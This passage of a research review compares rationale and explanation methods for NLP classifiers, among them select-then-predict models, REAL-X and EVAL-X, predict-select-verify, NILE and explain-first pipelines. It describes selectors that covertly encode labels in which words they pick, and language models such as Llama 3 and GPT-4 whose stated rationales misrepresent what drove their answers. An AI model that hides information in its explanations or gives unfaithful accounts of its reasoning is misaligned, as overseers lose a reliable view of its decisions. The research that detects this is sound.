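*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives one definition that covers the hyphen, the single pixel and the omitted blood test, which seem to be different faults. A selection carries information through the values of the selected inputs and through the fact that the selector chose them. The selection encodes if the choice adds information about the label that the values don't provide.

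Let v be a set of inputs, x_v their values and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. The selector encodes if, for selections that actually occur, the label y still depends on E_v after we know the values:

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

They give an example with three coin flips, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1. If C is 1, the label copies A with probability 0.9, and if C is 0, it copies B with probability 0.9. A selector looks at C and then shows only the coin that matters. Suppose it shows that A is 1. Someone who knew only this value would give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, because A has a 50% chance of being the coin that matters (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). Someone who also knew how the selector works would say 0.9, so the selection encodes C. If the selector showed C along with the relevant coin, both people would say 0.9, and the selection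 would no longer encode anything.

The review about Iran fits this definition too. The word "disappointed" predicts a negative label better when it is selected than it does in general, because the selector passes it on only after finding other evidence for that label.

A selection that doesn't encode includes every informative word that affected the choice. This is much closer to what the caseworker needs, but it isn't a full explanation. A selector that always keeps the first ten words of a letter doesn't encode, because its choice never varies, yet those ten words may be useless. The definition also doesn't describe how the predictor uses the words it gets.

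Whether the selection explains the model or only the data also depends on what y is. Puli and colleagues note that researchers often fail to distinguish these two kinds of explanation. If y is the correct label, the selection shows which inputs predict that label in the world. The selection can explain a model only if y is that model's own output.

### Do the remedies hold?

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to stop the predictor from learning the selector's habits. In their method, REAL-X, the predictor trains on random masks that keep each input with probability one half. A random mask says nothing about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values of the inputs it receives. The selector then learns to choose inputs that this predictor can use. (EVAL-X, the test that exposed L2X, trains its predictor in the same way.)

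On the handwritten digits, REAL-X was right 93.8% of the time with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. INVASE, another jointly trained method, dropped from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29. In the simulated data, REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time.

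However, Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X encodes when it can select only one input. In the coin example, its predictor has never learned the selector's rule, so when it receives A alone, it guesses that the label equals A. If the selector always showed A, this guess would be right 70% of the time. If the selector instead checks C and shows whichever coin matters, the guess is right 90% of the time. Training therefore rewards the selector for using C without showing it, even though the predictor infers nothing from which coin was selected. If the selector may show two coins, it does better to show C as well, because the predictor can then give the label a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7. So the remedy works when there is room to show everything relevant, but people want highlights because they are short.

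Puli and colleagues confirmed this with images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to selecting a single patch, REAL-X chose the relevant animal and left out the colour patch on every image.

The same weakness affects EVAL-X when it is used as a test. A non-encoding selection gets the best possible score, but among lower scores an encoding selection can beat a non-encoding one. On the animal images, an encoding selector that showed the relevant picture without the colour scored −0.41, where scores closer to zero are better. A crude non-encoding selector that always showed the same patch scored −0.61. Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding, measured as the amount of information that E_v gives about the label once the selected values are known. With this penalty, the encoding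 selector scored −0.87, below the non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always ranks non-encoding selections higher, but the proof assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice, other networks have to estimate them, and poor estimates can give a non-encoding selection a bad score.

Retraining a new predictor on each method's masked texts is a worse test, because a method can encode the label in the positions of the inputs it removes, and the new predictor can learn this code. *Don't be fooled* (2023), like Jethani and colleagues, warns that such methods can then score highly.

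A selection can also pass EVAL-X without reflecting how the model it is supposed to explain makes its decisions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selections built with no access to the model except its predicted labels. With only ten words per film review, EVAL-X recovered the label 83.7% of the time, which was high enough not to count as a sign of encoding. With longer selections it reached 92.5%, the same as the ordinary accuracy. So a good score means that a separately trained predictor can recover the label from the selected words, but it isn't evidence that the model based its decision on them.

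Other remedies use a predictor that has learned from full texts. Liu and colleagues found that jointly trained predictors could be accurate on selected words but fail on the full reviews those words came from, which suggests that the predictors had learned something other than the words' ordinary meaning. Their method first trains a predictor on full texts, then freezes it and uses it to check the selections during training. This improved overlap with human highlights by up to 8.6% over earlier methods. But this overlap measures how plausible a selection is, and the selector in the Iran example had learned to produce highlights like the human ones.

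Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, tested for encoding more directly. Her main task was FEVER, where a model must decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim. A model can barely do this without the claim, and one trained on the documents alone was right only 56% of the time. She trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The best of them selected none of it and were still right 78% to 80% of the time. A predictor trained on full texts was right only 49% of the time when given the same selected words.

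The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because a model trained on full texts might do badly on any list of fragments. In the first, every selected word came from the document, and the whole document supports only about 56% accuracy. Any accuracy above that must have come from the choice of words, which the selector made after reading the claim. This is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it. For one claim about Papua, the selection consisted almost entirely of repetitions of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", and the model correctly answered that the document supported the claim. Holvoet looked for the code in the selections but couldn't find it.

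These models had an incentive to leave out the claim, so they show only that encoding is possible, not that it is normal. But some of Holvoet's models left out nearly all of the claim even without the penalty. Across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the models selected anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some runs selected just 2% to 4% and still reached 75% to 77% accuracy. Whether the highlight fairly represented the evidence therefore depended partly on chance, and accuracy alone would not have revealed whether it did.

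Her remedy was an extra training term that penalises differences between the model's predictor and a frozen full-text predictor when both receive the same selected words. The average accuracy gap between the two fell from 21 percentage points to 8 when models selected 10% of the text, and from 11 to 3 when they selected 20%. Some of this improvement is expected, since the training term pushes the two predictors to agree. The stronger evidence is that the models now selected between 60% and 98% of the claim. However, the experiments cover only one design, and the evidence of encoding was weaker on a second, harder dataset. The frozen predictor also doesn't rule out the strategy that REAL-X failed to prevent, in which a selector computes an answer and then chooses words for which any predictor would give the same prediction.

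There is also evidence that joint training often finds the right words when they are easy to find. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) used reviews altered so that articles such as "a" and "the" revealed the label, which made the correct selection known in advance. All the models were more than 97% accurate, and all but one selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception, which was allowed the fewest words, tended to select the first few words of each review, although these still included some articles. All the models could have encoded the label in their choice of words, but nearly all learned to select the real evidence instead. That evidence was only a handful of short words, whereas on FEVER a model has to keep the claim as well as the relevant part of the document.

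Encoding can occur even when the selector wasn't trained to improve a predictor's accuracy. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and to select all the words it had based its choice on. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When an instruction to swap the two adjectives replaced the last sentence, Llama 3 selected only "resplendent". On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. Somebody reading only the selected words would conclude that the last sentence didn't matter, although changing it changed both the selection and the meaning of the review.

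## What is gained and lost when the rationale is chosen for a prediction already made?

If a model predicts from the full text and then selects a highlight as evidence, the highlight can't pass a hidden answer to the predictor, because the predictor has already made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg propose this order, which they call "predict-select-verify", as an alternative to select-then-predict models. The highlight only has to support the prediction, rather than contain everything behind it, and running the predictor again on the highlight can test whether it does.

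### Checking the evidence

The predictor m_p first reads the full text x and predicts ŷ = m_p(x). A selector then proposes a highlight h as evidence for ŷ. Finally, the same predictor receives the highlighted words alone, and the highlight passes only if the prediction stays the same:

m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ

Suppose the caseworker's model reads an appeal letter and predicts "reject", and the selector proposes a sentence about a missed deadline. If the predictor also answers "reject" when it receives only this sentence, the caseworker is shown the sentence as evidence. If it answers "uphold", the selector has to try other words from the letter.

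The caseworker gets the prediction made from the full letter, so adding highlights can't reduce its accuracy. But the predictor has to handle fragments as well as whole texts. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore start from BERT, a language model that learned by filling in blanked-out words, and include randomly highlighted texts when they train it for the task. Because these highlights are random, as in REAL-X, the predictor can't learn a code from them.

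A highlight that passes the check is enough for the prediction, but it may not be what produced it. In the film review about Iran, for example, the full-text predictor might answer "negative" only because of the word "Iran". If the selector proposes "disappointed", that highlight passes as long as the predictor also answers "negative" when given that word alone. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the full review would still turn the prediction positive, but neither the highlight nor the check would show this. The check runs the predictor on the highlight alone, and the predictor may treat that differently from the full text, whose prediction needs explaining.

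The check can also be too easy to pass. If a predictor answers "reject" when every word is blank, almost any uninformative highlight will count as evidence for rejection. Jacovi and Goldberg mention an earlier experiment in which researchers removed words step by step and found that the model still made the same prediction from surprisingly few words. They also acknowledge that a highlight can pass yet be trivial, like the single word "nice" from the long review of the book holder.

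### Finding what tips the prediction

The caseworker's search for the smallest addition that turns "uphold" back to "reject" gives more useful evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg define such contrastive highlights for a predicted class c and a highlight h that gives some other class ĉ:

h_c = the smallest h + h_Δ such that m_p((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The added words, h_Δ, changed the prediction. The user can choose h, or a program can use the longest highlight that gives ĉ.

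In one example, the predictor misclassified a business news story as science and technology. The story reported that a software flaw in Siemens mobile phones might hurt the company's earnings. Without the headline, the predictor classified the story correctly, but adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" restored the error.

This is better evidence of a cause than a highlight that only passes the check, because both inputs are close to the full story and differ by one word. If a user starts from three or four words instead, the comparison shows how the predictor treats those fragments, which may not be how it treats the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg also did not test whether contrastive highlights help people dispute or debug decisions.

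Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, apply a similar idea to models that generate text. A language model makes a separate prediction for every word, so each word needs its own rationale. For a predicted word y_t, they define the best rationale as the smallest set S of earlier words from which the model would still predict y_t:

minimise |S| such that y_t is the most probable next word given S

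Trying every set is impractical, since a context of only 20 words has more than a million possible sets. Greedy rationalization instead starts with no words and repeatedly adds whichever word gives y_t the highest probability, until y_t is the most probable word. In one illustration, the rationale for "bark" already contains "dogs". The method adds "loud" next because that would give "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" would give 0.13 and adding "The" would give 0.04.

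Ordinary language models aren't trained on contexts with gaps. When GPT-2 received only the word "the", placed anywhere but the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues corrected this by training the model further on texts with random words removed, which did not worsen its predictions from full contexts. However, the rationales then describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original one.

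Vafa and colleagues tested the greedy method on passages where one earlier word determines the answer. One passage mentions a flight to Japan, digresses about a dream, and stops just before the name of the capital. The greedy rationales averaged 7.1 words. The shortest rationales from six other methods, which ranked words by the network's gradients or attention weights, averaged 14.5. In 40 cases where they also searched every possible set of words, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones.

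Every greedy rationale included the word that determined the answer, but only 43% avoided the digression entirely, compared with 13% for the best of the other methods. The other 57% of greedy rationales included at least one word that should have been irrelevant. The model might use such words when it reads the full passage, or they might only help it make sense of a fragment. The definition doesn't distinguish these cases, because it only requires that the selected words be enough to produce the prediction.

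### Selecting words for a given label

A selector can also receive a label and still influence the final prediction. The "introspective" selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) works this way. A classifier first predicts a label from the full text. The selector then chooses words using the text and this label, and a separate predictor makes the final prediction from those words. This design is deliberately "predict-select-predict", the pattern that Jacovi and Goldberg later warned about. Yu and colleagues thought that ordinary selectors performed poorly partly because they had to justify an outcome without direct access to it.

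Models that judged a beer's appearance from 10% of the words in a review were 82.1% accurate with Lei and colleagues' design and 87.1% accurate with the introspective selector, which predicts the label before choosing words. A model that read the whole review reached 87.6%. But the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86.1% with Lei and colleagues' design to 68.4% with the introspective selector. A selector that already has the label can encode it in its choice of words.

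To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added a "complement predictor", which tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this predictor fails, so leaving out good evidence lowers the selector's reward. The overlap with human highlights recovered to 85.7%, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 86.2%.

In their experiment on shorter texts, which contained only the sentences about appearance, the introspective selector left out nearly all the evidence. A network trained on the words it left out was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the selected words. With the complement predictor, accuracy from the leftover words fell to 73.6%.

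However, this remedy controls only what the selector leaves out. A selector could include all the real evidence and still add a code for the final predictor to follow. And the selected words still don't show how the first classifier arrived at the label.

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) look for evidence for every class, not only the correct one. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews and another picks words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives the selected words and predicts which kind of review they came from. The selector for negative reviews is trained to fool the discriminator, while the selector for positive reviews is trained to help it predict correctly.

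Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while nearly every review contains a full stop. If the selector for positive reviews picks full stops, the other selector can do the same, and the discriminator can't tell them apart. If it picks "excellent", the other selector can match it only in the 5% of negative reviews that contain the word. The selector for positive reviews therefore does best by picking words that are much more common in positive reviews, and the other selector does best by picking the same words where it can. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this for texts treated as unordered collections of words that occur independently, though real reviews don't fit that description.

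In one beer review labeled positive for appearance, the method selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence. As negative evidence it selected "really light body like water", which criticizes how the beer felt in the mouth, not its appearance.

Chang and colleagues compared their method with selectors trained to find words that raised a fixed predictor's score for each class. The evidence their method selected for the correct label agreed better with human highlights in nearly every test. But this agreement measures plausibility, and their method shows which words indicate each label in the data, not why a particular classifier made its decision.

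### One explanation for every label

NILE, the system by Kumar and Talukdar that argues for every label before predicting, does the same for free-text rationales. Three copies of GPT-2 write the arguments, each trained only on human explanations for one label. A predictor then scores the labels, and the system shows the user the argument for the winning one. (The ST-RA model of Hase and colleagues also writes one explanation per answer.)

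In one version, the predictor gives each argument one score for how well it supports its label and another for how much it counts against that label. A bad argument for one label can then support another. For example, an argument for entailment that includes the claim "A dog is a cat" is evidence for contradiction.

Kumar and Talukdar compared several variants. NILE-PH receives only the three explanations, while NILE-NS also receives the sentence pair. The full NILE receives the same inputs as NILE-NS but is also trained to score mismatched explanations, taken from other sentence pairs with the same label, lower than the right one. A post-hoc version predicts from the sentence pair alone and then shows the explanation already written for that label. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SNLI and on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs that none of the systems trained on. Ranges cover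 different ways of combining the explanations.

| System | Input to the predictor | SNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-hoc | Sentence pair | 91.5 | 79.3 |
| Explain-then-predict | One explanation | 86.2 | 56.1 |
| NILE-PH | Three explanations | 84.1–88.1 | 55.0–61.3 |
| NILE-NS | Sentence pair and explanations | 90.9–91.1 | 74.8–77.1 |
| NILE | Sentence pair and explanations | 90.7–90.9 | 72.9 |

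Making the prediction depend on the explanations lowered the full NILE's accuracy by less than one percentage point on SNLI but by more than six on MNLI. Five annotators judged the explanations for the first 100 SNLI test pairs and on average found 81 to 82 correct for NILE, 81 for the post-hoc version and 71 for explain-then-predict. So people couldn't have told from the quality of the explanations whether the prediction depended on them, as in NILE, or was made first, as in the post-hoc version.

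Kumar and Talukdar therefore tested for dependence directly, first by removing the explanations. The NILE-NS variant that receives everything as one string dropped only from 91.7% to 91.2% accuracy, so it had hardly been using them. The other variants fell to 33.8%, roughly chance, but their design guaranteed this because they score each label through its explanation.

A better test was to replace each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair. A predictor that uses the reasons should then fail. NILE-NS still got 88–90% right, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the explanations' style. The full NILE's accuracy fell to 32–35%.

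Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that they designed the full NILE to avoid this shortcut, and that it could have learned others. A random explanation usually mentions people and objects that aren't in the sentence pair, so a predictor could learn to reject it just by comparing the words. When all three explanations are on topic, it could still tell them apart by style and ignore their reasons. A harder test would replace an explanation with one that mentions the same woman and child but gives a bad reason.

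### The case against explaining afterwards

A rationale written to fit a prediction can make a wrong or biased prediction look justified and hide its real cause. In the Iran example, a sensible word passed the check and concealed a prejudice. The class-wise selectors show how easy it is to find support for a wrong answer. Chang and colleagues showed people words selected from reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment. When the words were selected to support the wrong label, a wrong guess counted as a success. The selector succeeded 69% of the time for reviews of hotel cleanliness, although the words often came from comments on other aspects of the hotel.

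Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues more generally against explaining a model after the fact. A black box here is a model that is secret or too complicated for people to understand, and an explanation is a second, simpler model meant to reproduce most of its behavior. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box completely, the two would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

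Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction can give the wrong reasons. Rudin considers a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model, meant to explain the first, might use race to match its predictions fairly accurately. The explanation would then be that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is black, although that model never used race. She thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US bail and parole decisions. Here the explanation would attribute to a model a bias it may not have, whereas in the Iran example it hides a real one. Both errors are possible because the explainer only has to fit the predictions.

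Rudin also gives an example of an explanation that leaves out too much. Two heat maps show which parts of a photograph of a dog mattered for the label "Siberian husky" and for the label "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the map for the correct label would think it explained the decision.

Her alternative is to use models that people can understand directly. She reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She says that complicated models often have no advantage when the data consist of meaningful quantities like these. This helps less with the models discussed here, which work on raw text. She thinks some interpretability is possible without losing accuracy even for images, where deep learning has brought large gains, but she concedes that interpretability is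 much harder to define there.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't answer Rudin directly, but their claim for predict-select-verify is narrow enough that her main argument doesn't refute it. They claim only that the highlighted text supports the prediction, not that it includes all the evidence the predictor used. Rudin shows that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out or get something wrong. The statement "The model also predicts 'reject' from this sentence alone" leaves out a lot, but it is true, and anyone with access to the model can test it.

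A rationale chosen after the prediction need not mislead users if they know that it is evidence for the prediction and not a record of how the model made it. The caseworker can check the highlighted sentence about the missed deadline against the file, even if the model rejected the appeal for another reason. Captioning that sentence "why the model rejected this appeal" would be misleading.

Showing evidence for the other classes would answer part of Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute. If the evidence for "uphold" looks as good as the evidence for "reject", the caseworker knows that the highlight for "reject" isn't enough to decide the case. Class-wise selection and NILE both produce this kind of evidence, but the user would also have to see the arguments for the labels the model didn't predict.

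But honest labelling doesn't help an auditor who is looking for bias. Knowing that "disappointed" supports a negative prediction doesn't tell the auditor whether the film model penalises Iran. To find out, the auditor would have to change "Iran" and run the model again, or use a rationale that depends on more than the text and the label.

### Tying the rationale to the predictor

Some recent work tries to make explanations written after a prediction depend more closely on the model they explain. Zhao and Daumé (2025) observe in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation can't support a prediction and its opposite equally well. They asked GPT-4 to explain why a hotel review was truthful and then why the same review was deceptive. Both explanations cited the review's very positive language.

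To measure this, they compare how strongly the model favours its answer a with and without the explanation e, for a question q:

score = log [p(a | q, e) / p(not a | q, e)] − log [p(a | q) / p(not a | q)]

Suppose the model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.6 from the review alone and 0.9 once the explanation is added. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6, and the score is log 6, or about 1.8. If the explanation instead lowers the probability to 0.5, the score is about −0.4, so the explanation counts against the answer it should justify. By this measure, between 62% and 86% of the explanations from three language models were inconsistent with their predictions.

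Zhao and Daumé then had the models write many explanations for each prediction and trained them to prefer the highest-scoring ones. This improved the scores by 43% to 292%. To test whether the explanations had also become more faithful, they trained other models to imitate the original model's predictions, using its explanations as extra training data. Explanations from the improved models made the imitations up to 9.7% better.

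The score is a graded, free-text version of the check in predict-select-verify and has a similar weakness. It measures how the model's output responds to an explanation, not how the model computed its answer. An explanation that asserted the review was fake without giving any reason might still score well. The imitation test partly guards against this, because the imitating models don't receive explanations when they are tested.

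Sun's two techniques, published in 2025 and 2026, instead use highlights to make free-text explanations more faithful. Highlights can come from deleting words and measuring the effect on the prediction, or from gradients computed inside the network. They can also mark pairs of words that matter together, such as a name that occurs both in a claim and in the evidence for it. Such highlights give the explainer information about the predictor that the input and the label don't contain. For the Iran review, they could show that "Iran" had a large effect, and the explainer could then mention it. But the explainer can still leave the word out, and the highlights may be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on whether attention or gradient scores show which words a model relied on.

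## Which dependence worked better in models trained on human explanations?

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups compared these structures by training small models on human explanations. Most groups trained T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, the commonsense questions and explanations that Rajani and colleagues published. CoS-E v1.0 has three answer choices per question, and v1.11 has five.

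More recent studies prompt large general-purpose models instead. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) puts explanations from e-SNLI and similar datasets into the prompts of models such as Llama-70B. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compares the two orders in prompted models such as Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 300 times the size of T5-Base. The older results are therefore a poor guide to how current models behave. But the older studies controlled exactly what each part of a system received, so it is easier to tell why one structure did better than another.

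### The first comparison

Camburu and colleagues built both structures from recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. Their label-first model started its explanation from the predicted label. In their explain-first model, a separate network predicted the label from the explanation alone. They also tried adding attention to the explain-first model, which lets the network use individual words of the input as it generates the explanation.

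| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Correct explanations (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 84.01 | – |
| Label first | 83.96 | 34.68 |
| Explanation first | 81.59 | 49.80 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 |

The accuracies are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations below half a point, so explaining first probably does reduce accuracy by just over two points. The figures for explanations are much less certain. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, and for the label-first model they counted only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. With samples this small, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points.

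Camburu and colleagues also selected the models by different criteria. They chose the label-first model for its label accuracy, and trained it on both labels and explanations. They chose the explain-first models for how well they predicted the wording of human explanations, and trained the network that wrote the explanations only on explanations. They credit the better explanations to this narrower training. Attention accounts for another 14 points, but they didn't try it in the label-first model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explaining first produces better explanations.

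Camburu and colleagues say that when a model explains first, we can be more confident that it predicted a correct label for the right reasons. But the model with attention got about 82% of labels right and 64% of explanations. If its label accuracy on the pairs whose explanations were graded was close to its overall accuracy, at least a fifth of its correct labels came from explanations that were wrong or incomplete.

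One pair shows how this can happen. The premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside one. The model without attention wrote that the firemen "are putting out of a subway station", which is nonsense, and that this "doesn't imply" that they are putting out a fire. The second network correctly answered "neutral", which it could have done from the words "doesn't imply" alone.

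The label-first model had the opposite problem. It still labelled 57% of sentence pairs correctly on MNLI, which contains kinds of text it hadn't trained on. But when Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations for the first 100 pairs, only 1.92% of the explanations given with correct labels were right. Most of the others were nonsense or off topic. The labels could remain fairly accurate despite this because they didn't depend on the explanations.

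### Why explaining first lost accuracy

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a strict explain-then-predict pipeline with a joint model, using T5-Base for both. The joint model writes the label before the rationale, so the rationale can depend on the label but not the reverse. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
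| Joint, label first | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Strict pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

One possible reason for the pipeline's losses is that its rationales weren't sufficient. To test this, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained two predictors on human rationales. One received only the rationale (plus the answer choices for CoS-E), and the other also received the original input. If human rationales were sufficient, the second predictor would do no better than the first.

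| Predictor receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale only (%) | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Input and rationale (%) | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Gain from the input (points) | 1.05 | 5.58 | 12.21 |

A predictor that receives "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", but not the hamburger question itself, can't determine whether the question was about what people are trying to do or how the hamburger was. Little information is missing in e-SNLI, because its workers had to write self-contained explanations.

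The largest gap, on v1.11, overstates the problem. Hase and colleagues report that about 20% of the explanations in v1.11 belong to a small set of duplicates unrelated to their questions. These are certainly insufficient, but only because they are bad data. v1.0 doesn't have this fault, so its gap of 5.58 points is better evidence that ordinary, sensible explanations often aren't sufficient.

Even so, insufficiency can't account for most of the pipeline's loss. On v1.0, the rationale-only predictor was right 84.84% of the time with human rationales but only 53.47% of the time with generated ones. The people who wrote the human rationales already knew the answer, while the generator wasn't given it. But the label-only model wasn't given the answer either, and it still scored almost 16 points higher than the pipeline.

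An experiment by Jang and Lukasiewicz suggests another cause. Their explain-first predictor receives the explanation and also the question, which the strict pipeline's predictor lacks. Trained on all the human explanations in v1.0, it reached only 55.96%, close to the strict pipeline's result. When they trained it on generated explanations instead, it reached 65.13%, about the same as their predict-then-explain model (65.05%).

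The difference comes from a mismatch between training and use. Human explanations nearly always support the right answer and often mention it, so a predictor trained on them learns to follow the explanation. In use, it receives generated explanations, which are often wrong, and follows those too. A predictor trained on generated explanations can learn how much to rely on them. Jang and Lukasiewicz also blame exposure bias. A text generator learns by continuing sentences that people wrote, but in use it continues its own, so one early mistake can lead to others. Their experiment shows the combined effect of such differences between human and generated text, but doesn't show how much each contributes.

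The predictor also had the question, so its accuracy could have recovered because it ignored unreliable explanations rather than because it made good use of them. Kumar and Talukdar tested for this with NILE by removing or swapping the explanations, but Jang and Lukasiewicz report no such test. Hase and colleagues also trained predictors on the input and generated explanations. Their predictors were about as accurate as one that received no explanations, which is also what we would expect if the explanations had little effect.

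### Learning from examples without explanations

Explanations cost much more to collect than labels, so a developer may have them for only a small fraction of the labeled examples. A predict-then-explain system can still train its predictor on all the labeled examples, and only its explainer is limited to those with explanations. In an explain-then-predict system, the predictor is also limited to those examples unless a model generates the missing explanations, because it takes an explanation as input.

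Jang and Lukasiewicz simulated this by withholding some of the explanations in e-SNLI. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | 10% of explanations | 30% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 87.65 | 89.14 | 90.91 |
| Explain-then-predict, trained on human explanations | 83.87 | 87.12 | 89.22 |
| Explain-then-predict, trained on generated explanations | 90.16 | 90.21 | 90.34 |
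| Predict-then-explain | 90.81 | 90.81 | 90.81 |

The last row doesn't change because its predictor never receives an explanation. With 10% of the explanations, that predictor still trained on about 549,000 labelled pairs, while the explain-first predictor in the second row trained on about 55,000. Most of the gap between 90.81% and 83.87% therefore comes from the difference in the number of labels, so it is weak evidence about whether explanations help with prediction.

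For the third row, Jang and Lukasiewicz trained an explainer on the available human explanations, used it to generate explanations for the whole training set, and trained the predictor on those. With 10% of the human explanations, this gave the predictor ten times as many examples and also removed the mismatch, so the rise to 90.16% reflects both changes. With 100%, the number of examples was the same in both rows, and removing the mismatch added 1.12 points. On the two versions of CoS-E, removing the mismatch added about nine points, probably because the generated explanations there were much worse than the human ones.

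Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that predict-then-explain is always more efficient to train, because it performs about as well or better without the extra step of generating explanations, which took them more than four hours for e-SNLI. "Always" is a strong claim to base on two datasets and one underlying model. Their advice is still reasonable for a developer who mainly wants accurate labels, but it doesn't help someone who needs the prediction to depend on the rationale.

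They also trained predictors to recover the correct label from each system's explanations alone. On CoS-E v1.11, the predictors were right for 57.99% of the predict-first explanations and 36.15% of the explain-first ones. But the predict-first explainer received a label that was already right 57.74% of the time, so it could have achieved most of its score by conveying that label in its explanations.

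A separate explainer can write an explanation for any label it receives. In one example, the premise is that a bird is flapping its wings on the water, and the hypothesis is that a duck is swimming in the lake. Given the correct label, "neutral", the explainer wrote "Not all birds are a duck." Given the model's wrong prediction, "contradiction", it wrote "A bird is not a duck." So the rationale depends on the label, as evidence for a decision should, but the explainer supported the wrong label with a false statement.

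### Are a joint model's label and rationale connected?

A joint model might learn to label and to explain as two separate skills, even though one network does both. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this, both of which measure a rationale's quality by its simulatability.

The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label and the rationale are connected, they should fail at similar levels of noise. For the hamburger question, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation at noise levels from 0 to 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and rationales also failed at similar noise levels in the other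 two datasets.

The label and rationale failing together under noise is weak evidence that they are connected, because enough noise will ruin anything a network writes. Wiegreffe and colleagues also counted the label as wrong when the model stopped printing the marker that separates label from rationale, so a general breakdown in the output would look like both failing together.

The second test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input words matter for the label and the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues used gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect an output, to find the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that mattered most for the label. They hid those words, retrained the model and measured how much worse its rationales became. They then did the reverse, hiding the words that mattered most for the rationale and measuring label accuracy. On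 all three datasets, hiding the important words reduced rationale quality and label accuracy more than hiding the same number of random words did.

However, two unconnected models might also pass this test. For the swing pair, "mother" and "daughter" matter both for choosing the label and for explaining it. Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't run the tests on a separately trained predictor and explainer, which would have shown how much agreement to expect without a connection. They claim only that the tests are a necessary check. A joint model that failed them would be a poor source of explanations, but a model could pass and still write rationales that misrepresent how it chose the label.

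### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

*REV* (2022) points out two further problems with Wiegreffe and colleagues' measure of rationale quality. The measure uses the correct label instead of the model's own output, so if a model wrongly answers "indigestion" and explains that answer well, the explanation lowers the score. The measure also doesn't account for label leakage. Hase and colleagues' measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), addresses both problems.

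Their observer, or simulator, is a T5-Base model trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. For each example it makes three predictions of the output ŷ: from the input x, from the explanation ê, and from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. For each example, the effect of the explanation is

effect = 1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]

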